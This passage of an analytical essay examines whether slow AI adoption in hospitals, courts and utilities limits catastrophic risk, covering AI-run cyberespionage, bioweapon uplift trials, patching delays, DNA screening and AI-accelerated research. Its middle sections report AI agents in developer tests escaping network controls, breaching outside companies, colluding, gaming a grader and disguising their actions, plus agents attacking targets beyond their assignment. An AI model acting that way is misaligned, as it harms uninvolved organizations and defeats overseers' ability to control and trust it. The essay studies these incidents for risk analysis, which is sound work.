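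Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance", which appears to include this rule. The published text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but a classified annex may contain a replacement. A presidential memorandum can't repeal the defence act of December 2024, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. That principle covers only how orders are carried out, so a president could still decide within minutes, based on an AI system's mistaken warning, without violating it.

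## Catastrophic harm that needs no regulated sector

AI could also cause a catastrophe outside the armed forces while hospitals, courts and power companies stay cautious. Three possible routes cast doubt on the fourth premise of the slow-adoption argument, that catastrophic harm comes mainly through the use of AI in safety-critical sectors. An attacker could use AI to break into computer networks or make a pathogen. AI agents could get out of control during a developer's own tests. And developers could use AI to build much more capable AI, which would increase both dangers.

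Slow adoption doesn't reduce the part of the hazard formula that covers these routes. How much they weaken the premise depends on who would have to adopt AI for the harm to happen, and on what else could prevent it.

### Attacks on computer networks

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

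People chose the targets and stepped in at only about four to six important decision points in each intrusion, while AI did 80% to 90% of the work. In attacks that Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, people were still directing the AI closely. Spies don't need a permit or malpractice insurance, and they don't have to answer to a licensing board. By comparison, Doctronic's prescribing AI still had a doctor reviewing its work after seven months.

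The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures the amount of work rather than its importance. Choosing whom to attack, for example, takes little time but largely determines how much harm an attack can do. Still, only the attackers had to adopt AI, and an organization that had banned Claude from its offices would have been just as suitable a target.

Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, and Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But unreliability is a much smaller problem for an attacker than for a hospital, which could not use an AI that failed nine patients in ten. An attacker whose AI fails against nine targets in ten has a 96% chance of getting into at least one of 30 targets, assuming the attempts are independent.

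Unreliability matters much more to an attacker who needs every attempt to succeed. If each attempt has the same one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of shutting down ten power companies together is one in ten billion. It would be far higher if all ten used the same faulty software.

Attackers have already reached many organizations through one program. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, relays findings by the security company GreyNoise about an AI-run campaign in September 2026 that hit 395 organizations in 48 countries, all using the same office software. At an American high school, the attacker gained control of the network seven minutes after breaking in. At most of the other victims GreyNoise identified, the attacker did not get that far.

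In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it before. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore better evidence about poorly protected networks than about those of a well-run power company.

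The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal who gives such a model one target might therefore harm others by accident, which would combine misuse with misalignment.

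Developers can make attacks harder. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts as it identified them, over about ten days. It could do this because the spies were using its service, but a developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its leading models soon.

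Narayanan and Kapoor want to put most of the protection against AI misuse at its targets instead of relying on models to refuse harmful requests. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, because the harm depends on what the user does with it.

None of these attacks came close to causing a million deaths. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed, and most criminals want money. To kill on that scale through computer networks, an attacker would have to cut off power, water or medical care to a great many people for weeks, despite operators' efforts to restore it. Few groups have a reason to do this, and a government that tried would risk war. Slow adoption of AI in hospitals and courts does not create any of these serious obstacles.

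### Biological weapons and practical skill

A pathogen could cause a catastrophe more directly than a cyberattack, because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. A small group might be enough to start an outbreak, and the victims would not need any connection with AI. The risk from AI depends on whether it can give such a group an ability the group lacks.

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to some of the work involved in producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

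Roughly four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect even if AI had doubled the chance of success. The AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that it did not help them at all.

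One likely reason is that people learn laboratory work by doing it. A chatbot can explain how to keep cells alive in a dish, but a beginner still has to do it without contaminating them, and may not recognize what went wrong if they fail. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, like the knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor think will slow AI in ordinary organizations.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Since July 2025, OpenAI has applied extra safeguards against biological misuse to its leading models as a precaution. It said then that it had no definite evidence the models could help a beginner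 do severe harm.

These later assessments don't contradict the trial, because Anthropic's warning concerns groups that already have money and expertise. Such a group might have skilled laboratory workers and lack only the solution to one difficult problem. But developers base their judgments mostly on tests and expert opinion, and no one seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. So it is unclear how much practical help today's AI could give beginners.

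Biological attacks are harder to carry out because laboratory work is difficult. That difficulty does not come from slow adoption of AI in medicine, and it would be the same whether every hospital let AI prescribe drugs or banned AI.

If research laboratories hand more of their manual work to robots that AI can operate, an attacker with access to such a laboratory would need less skill. Slow adoption of laboratory automation might then reduce the risk, and so would careful checks on who can use the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best places to stop biological attacks are where attackers buy what they need and where suppliers screen their orders. Defenses there would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

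### Agents that got out of their tests

AI can harm outsiders before its developer has sold or released it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running these models reached the internet despite controls meant to prevent it, and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

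The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for one of the company's security tools. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

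OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some joined even though they recognized that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the rest from spreading private data.

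The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool OpenAI's automatic grader. Many of them had tasks that were impossible, though the people who wrote the tasks had not realized it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the grader would check how they had found them. It made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

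No agent seems to have been trying to gain lasting power or hurt anyone, which is some comfort. But an agent can cause serious harm without either aim. These agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test they were trying to pass.

Investigators may find it harder to understand the next incident. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. They were trying to mislead the grader, but the same false records could mislead an investigator. METR also had to work quickly. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand very long records by relying heavily on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

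Hugging Face could not have adopted the model that attacked it, because OpenAI kept the model for internal use. The attack could happen with only the developer using the model. OpenAI had not given the model any authority over Hugging Face's servers. A survey of how much authority companies give to AI would have missed the danger, because the agents used access that nobody had meant to give them.

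### Other organizations that agents reached

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed. Meta has also disclosed that its AI hacked real systems during testing.

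Anthropic found these three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). A hospital trying out an AI on a few hundred patients would almost certainly not see a fault that rare. At the same rate, a developer that carried out a million runs would have about 21 incidents. Developers run AI on such a scale that they regularly encounter rare faults, long before careful customers have used the model.

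In September 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* reported that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Investigators found no patient records among the files. Australian doctors could not have prevented this by using AI cautiously, because the agent belonged to a company on another continent.

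In most of the reported cases, agents read or copied data, but *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions one in which they altered another organization's database. Altering data can be more dangerous than reading it. If an agent changed the doses in a hospital's records, patients could be harmed even if the hospital used no AI.

India's national computer-emergency team described more cases in October. Eurasia Review reports that agents belonging to unnamed AI developers had read business records, including personal and confidential information, at Indian organizations. The organizations learned of this only because the developers told them. All these counts are minimums, because they include only incidents that a developer found in its records and chose to disclose.

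The developers responded by tightening their controls. OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. In October, Anthropic went further and stopped giving Claude live internet access in internal tests after another incident, in which Claude submitted an online form without authorization, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026).

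OpenAI did not use all the protection it had available in these tests. It already had a system that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not applied it here. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made attacks on its infrastructure over 100 times rarer. A team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in July did not understand its importance. The main limit on this route to catastrophe is therefore the care that developers take over their own tests.

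As far as these reports show, the incidents killed nobody and did only limited damage. To cause an irreversible loss of human control, agents would probably have to stay hidden on a developer's computers, survive attempts to remove them, and influence the training of later models. OpenAI's agents got as far as gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters on July 19. A security alert the same day led OpenAI to discover what they were doing and begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". This description seems fair, because the agents could do all this without a plan for taking control, and more capable agents might be harder to detect.

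### AI that helps to build AI

The AI Futures Project argues that the barriers that slow other organizations hardly apply to AI developers, who face little regulation, are extremely good at using AI, and can start using a new model as soon as it exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be its use to speed up AI research.

A developer needs no regulator's approval to let a model design an experiment, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than injuring a patient. The work is already digital, and most of the staff who would have to change their habits are programmers. Reliability also matters less when researchers can test an idea and discard it if it fails. But the break-in at Hugging Face shows that work inside a developer can still harm outsiders.

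In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This is very fast adoption, but Claude led the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude had led. The figure also comes from a company that sells Claude, and leading 26% of the work does not necessarily mean producing 26% of the progress.

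Even if the figure is right, the speedup in AI progress could differ from 26%. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time, so it would go about 35% faster. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. In practice, Claude also helps people with the other 74%, which could make the gain larger, but people have to supervise the work it leads, which makes the gain smaller.

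There is no evidence so far of a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This counts against the idea that a loop of rapid AI self-improvement has already begun, but it is much weaker evidence against one starting in the next few years. If AI's share of the work of developing AI kept growing as it did between February and August, the remaining slow part would soon be much smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research effort will bring proportionately more progress. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but the field tends to crowd around popular ideas. For decades researchers neglected neural networks, which now underlie almost all leading AI. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that new ideas have more trouble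 breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI could make this problem worse if it mainly produces more work on already popular ideas.

The two sides agree that AI's role in research will grow gradually, but they disagree about how fast that growth can be. The AI Futures Project compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still far too steep to ski down. Gradual growth can still leave regulators and safety researchers with too little time.

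Self-improving AI would cause a catastrophe only if the resulting models helped an attacker, escaped their developer's control or took over so much of society's work that people lost their influence. It could increase these dangers even if only a handful of developers adopted AI. Hospitals can refuse to use the resulting models, but that would not prevent developers from building them.

### The reply that the limits lie outside the AI

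In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a reply that doesn't depend on the speed of AI research. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If an AI discovers a promising drug, for example, a laboratory still has to make it and patients have to take it, and more thinking by the AI wouldn't shorten the time needed to see whether they recover.

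The essay behind the guide splits the argument into two steps. Growing capabilities may give AI systems more power, meaning more ability to change the world, and growing power may then lead to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen and try to make sure that a powerful AI will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but think people can deny AI the access and resources that would turn capability into power.

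The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently capable AI could get around many of these limits, for example by learning from less experience or by helping its developer sway officials. No one can test this on today's models, because the disagreement is about AI that doesn't exist yet. But the external limits can be compared with what the three routes would require now.

| Route | Access | Resources | Time |
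|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in computer networks | Well-defended systems keep many intruders out | Attackers have money and computers; AI adds skill and labour | A weak limit, because AI works faster than people |
| Attackers who want a pathogen | Suppliers can refuse to sell materials | A laboratory, equipment and practical skill | Physical work takes time, and failures cost more |
| Agents in a developer's tests | The developer's controls, which agents have got past | The developer supplies the computers | Until someone notices and stops the test |
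| AI that builds AI | The developer grants it willingly | Chips, electricity and money | Experiments and training take time |

The reply is strongest for biology. Better advice from AI doesn't give an attacker a laboratory or make living cells grow faster. These limits are weaker for a government programme that already has a laboratory and trained staff, and Anthropic sees the greatest potential for AI to help in such programmes.

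This argument is weaker for computer networks, where speed is an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks require superhuman speed, and that people can build narrow automatic tools for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. Network attacks may be another exception. At the height of the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. OpenAI has concluded that its safeguards must now work as fast as the agents. Defenders can use narrow automatic tools too, but a person who reviews each alert may be too slow.

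The incidents in developers' tests are the hardest to reconcile with the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to decide what access a capable AI gets, but OpenAI's agents reached the open internet even though OpenAI had decided they shouldn't have access to it. They used their skill at exploiting software to gain control over servers, a small version of the step from capability to power. These agents had plenty of resources because OpenAI was paying for the computers, whereas an agent that copied itself onto other people's computers would have to find its own resources and could lose them whenever an owner noticed.

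Still, controlling servers is far from controlling a country. The agents couldn't build anything or make anyone obey them, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that the missing protection was ordinary security and monitoring, which OpenAI knew how to provide. The guide says the limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external. The claim is therefore partly a recommendation, which protects people only where someone has followed it.

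When AI builds AI, the external limits affect the speed of progress more than its direction. Training a large model takes months and many chips, testing new ideas also takes computing power, and factories can make only so many chips in a year. But developers are already spending enormous sums to get more chips, and AI could find ways to do the same research with fewer. The limits might turn an explosion into several years of fast progress, but AI would still change much faster than a hospital normally does.

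Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim. An attacker or a developer can cause serious harm without a hospital, court or power company adopting AI, and the worst outcomes people fear from them wouldn't require such adoption either. This doesn't show that such a catastrophe is likely. The obstacles are large in biology and uncertain for loss of control, but they come from the laboratory skill required, security, suppliers and the care of a few developers. Slow adoption in regulated sectors doesn't guarantee any of these.

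Slow adoption does help in one way on these routes, because it leaves an escaped or misused AI with less to take over. Suppose a power company lets AI agents run its grid. An attacker who gained control of those agents could immediately switch off the power, using authority the company had already granted. If the company had kept people in charge, the attacker would have to break into the control system and understand how it worked. Refusing to delegate authority to AI removes one way of reaching the grid, but attackers could still get in through a poorly protected control system connected to the internet.

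## How slow adoption can leave critical services exposed

A power company that keeps AI away from its controls still has to defend itself against attackers who use AI. The caution and lack of staff that delay a new AI system can also delay new defences, including security updates. Slow adoption might therefore raise the risk of catastrophe in one way while lowering it in another.

### Defences that somebody has to install

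Many of the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are older than AI-assisted attacks. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists existing protections against fraudulent emails: filters that look for suspicious patterns, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training. They expect stronger versions of such defences to work against AI-assisted attackers. Hardened infrastructure would also limit what a misaligned AI could do, since the AI would face the same security barriers as a criminal.

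These defences spread at different speeds. An email provider can improve its filter for every customer overnight, and a browser can update itself. But a water company has to replace its own outdated pump controllers, and a hospital has to train its own staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion implies that defences each organisation must put in place itself will also arrive slowly.

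AI's unreliability is a further obstacle to using it for defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that critical sectors struggle to adopt AI security tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, a constraint attackers do not face. A hospital's AI tool may interrupt a patient's treatment if it wrongly shuts down a computer.

### From a flaw to a fix

Most software contains flaws that an intruder could exploit. A typical flaw goes through four steps:

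1. Somebody finds the flaw, perhaps with AI.
2. The software's developer writes a fix, called a patch, and releases it.
3. Each organization that uses the software tests the patch, to make sure it doesn't break anything.
4. The organization installs the patch.

Attackers can use the flaw from the day they have a working attack until the organization finishes step 4. Releasing the patch can help them, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites British government findings from 2023 that a working attack is usually available on criminal forums within a week of the patch's release. Four months after the release, a tenth of devices may still lack the patch.

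If both dates are counted from the release of the patch, the exposure is:

**days exposed = day of installation − day the attack is ready**

If the organization installs the patch first, the exposure is zero. The figures below are illustrative, except for the seven days by which the attack precedes the patch, which is the estimated average for 2025.

| Case | Attack ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
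|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attackers work without AI | Day 60 | Day 45 | 0 |
| AI helps only the attackers | Day 5 | Day 45 | 40 |
| AI also helps the organization test patches | Day 5 | Day 10 | 5 |
| Attack begins a week before the patch | Day −7 | Day 45 | 52 |
| Same attack, patch installed at once | Day −7 | Day 0 | 7 |

In the second case, the organization is as careful as before, but its exposure rises from zero to 40 days because attackers have become faster.

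Microsoft released a patch for Windows in March 2017, and 59 days later a worm called WannaCry began to spread through computers without the patch. Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. A trust that took 45 days to install the patch would have been protected. If the attackers had needed only five days, the same trust would have been vulnerable for 40 days.

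WannaCry also shows that such an attack can fall far short of a catastrophe. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, but a later study found no measurable increase in deaths. On the first day, a researcher happened to find a way to stop the worm. An attack that lasted for weeks and also cut off power or water could do far more damage.

### How long organizations take

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how quickly organizations fix flaws that attackers are known to be using. The median full fix took 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. CyberScoop reports that the figures cover more than 13,000 organizations.

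Part of the reason is that they had more to fix. The median organization had 16 such flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. If it took the median time to patch each one, it would have had about one unpatched on an average day in 2024 and about two in 2025.

Verizon's patching times cover all sectors together, but hospitals and utilities have good reasons to be slower than average. CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* explains that energy, transport and utility companies can't easily take systems offline to update them. Their equipment also stays in use for a long time. The FBI warned in 2022 that hospitals often keep medical devices for 10 to 30 years, which can outlast the manufacturer's software support. Once support ends, there may be no patch to install.

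Still, it is unclear whether sectors slow to adopt AI are also the most exposed to unpatched flaws. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 20% of the health-care breaches that Verizon studied, compared with 22% in finance, which has adopted AI much faster, and 38% in manufacturing. These are shares of each sector's breaches, so they don't measure how often hospitals are attacked. They also cover only attacks that obtained data, though an attack that cut power or stopped a ventilator would matter more for catastrophe.

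Attackers now exploit software flaws sooner. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculates when attackers first exploit a flaw relative to the release of its patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. These averages include only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never used.

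AI does not account for all of this change. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* reported that the average had already fallen to five days by 2023, and AI was much worse at finding flaws then. Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), says that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organizational failures. Verizon, by contrast, claims that AI is shrinking the time defenders have from months to hours. Skilled attackers evidently did not need AI to outpace slow organizations, but AI could let many less skilled attackers do the same.

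Faster patching can't help against an attack that comes before the patch. Organizations then have to limit what an intruder can reach, notice the intrusion and restore their systems from backups. These defences are old and don't require AI, but organizations still have to adopt them.

### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also used the model to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and use. Hospitals, banks and transport companies depend on such software, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, and volunteers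 maintain much of it.

The volunteers could not patch flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97, or 6%, had patches, according to a copy of its public count posted by the security project Openwall (2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

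In May, Anthropic said the low number of patches was partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have no known patch more than five months later.

There are some reasons to discount these figures. Anthropic sent almost two thirds of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Others concern minor flaws, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic has since published more details, but outsiders still can't examine most of the flaws.

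Independent data also show a sharp rise in discoveries. The research group Epoch AI counted flaws published by 21 major software organizations. These organizations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced its model. Epoch AI notes that part of the rise may have come from more people looking for flaws.

Finding flaws faster helps only if people can also fix them faster. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and receives reports of 15. If AI triples the reports to 45, the team falls behind by 25 flaws every month, even if every report is correct. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this as a queue and concludes that organizations also need to fix more flaws, start with the most dangerous, and connect fewer of their systems. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) warns that an organization that patches quickly can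 still fall behind attackers if it finds too few of its own flaws.

AI can write patches too, with mixed results so far. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws the organizers planted and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents in which defenders patched 54.3% of flaws, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion.

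*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the AI attacker could read each patch and try again. The attacker won nearly every round, sometimes by getting around a patch that had stopped its first attack. The same agents kept playing, so the rounds were not independent, and the result doesn't show how often AI-written patches fail in ordinary use. It does suggest that checking whether a patch stops the original attack is not enough, and further testing takes time.

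### Who benefits from early access

Defenders gain most when the same organization finds a flaw, fixes it and installs the patch. An earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version. Most Firefox users get such patches automatically and don't need to know that AI was involved.

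Google's work on open-source code, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, is another good example. Google tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. It began using language models to write more of these tests, and in November 2024 it reported that they had found 26 new flaws. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for about 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have an advantage because they can search their own systems first, and that restricting AI could take this advantage away.

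This argument applies better to software developers than to hospitals. A hospital usually can't read or change the code in its infusion pumps, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to release a patch and then has to install the patch itself.

To reach more of these sectors, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that it would give access to about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and health care. Many supply software that thousands of other organizations use. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people, so it was sensible to start with them.

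A small town's water company would not qualify as a partner. It can benefit indirectly if its supplier is one, but only after it installs the supplier's patches. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools, but it has only about 200 partners. In June, it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Early access therefore gives defenders a head start of about a year, which is long enough for Mozilla but may be too short for a utility that updates its control systems once a year.

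### Screening orders for DNA

Screening by companies that make DNA to order is one of the most important downstream defences against biological weapons. These companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have agreed to do this, has long estimated that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. An attacker needs to find only one careless company in the other 20%.

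Companies that screen orders can also miss dangerous ones. In a test described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and turning them into a virus would take considerable laboratory skill. But the test shows that the share of dangerous orders companies stop may be much lower than the 80% of orders they screen.

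DNA companies screen orders for dangerous sequences with software that needs updates. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening programs often failed to recognize them. They warned the programs' developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A DNA company that has not installed such an update may miss designs that the new version would catch, just as an unpatched hospital computer remains open to attacks that a patch would block.

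In 2025 no American law required every DNA company to screen its orders. The White House's AI plan that July proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. Such a rule would encourage more companies to do so, but an attacker with private money could still look for one that doesn't.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, as the study broadly defines it, within five years, even if organizations and governments took practical precautions.

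### When old systems are safer

Old equipment can also protect a service if people can run it by hand or if it isn't connected to the internet. In December 2015 attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. A company that had replaced its manual switches and laid off the workers who knew how to use them might have taken much longer to restore power.

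Isolation makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. The attack took extensive expertise and knowledge of the site, which few attackers have. But many old systems are no longer isolated because their owners connected them to the internet for remote maintenance, so attackers can now reach their weaknesses online.

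Refusing new AI tools also avoids some new weaknesses. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it may follow them. Kutscher describes malicious software that looked for AI tools on a victim's computer and used them to search for files that could contain login details. AI coding assistants can also add flaws to the programs they help write.

However, employees may use AI even if their organization has not officially adopted it. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of AI users did so through accounts their employer did not control. Code was the type of data they most often sent to outside AI services against company rules. Employees at a utility that has not adopted AI could therefore still expose the code for its systems to an outside service.

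### Authority and defence are separate choices

A power company can keep people in charge of its grid and still install patches within a week. Its slow adoption of AI protects it because an attacker who gets in finds no AI with authority over the grid. Another company could let AI run its grid but take months to patch flaws, and that delay would protect nobody.

The earlier hazard formula shows how easily slow defence could cancel the benefit of slow delegation. In the example where slow sectors and other routes each contributed a 1% risk per year, spreading adoption over 20 years cut the first decade's cumulative hazard by 0.075. Poor defences would cancel this if they raised the hazard through other routes from 1% to 1.75% a year. If only a tenth of the hazard ran through slow sectors, a rise from 1.8% to 1.95% would be enough. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that when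 most of the danger comes from outside the slow sectors, a small weakness in defence can outweigh the benefit of a long delay in delegation.

Most of the defences discussed here give AI no authority. A hospital can install patches, keep backups, disconnect equipment that doesn't need the internet and practise working on paper. AI can also look for flaws or draft a patch for a person to test.

The choices are harder to separate when a defence has to work faster than people can. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that defenders must match the speed of AI attackers, which means letting AI agents respond without waiting for approval. An agent with that power could shut down a hospital by mistake, or an attacker could take it over and do so deliberately. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 did so much damage because the security software had deep access to the computers it protected. A hospital could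 limit the danger by letting an agent disconnect office computers immediately, since staff can easily reconnect them, but requiring a person's approval before it does anything to a ventilator.
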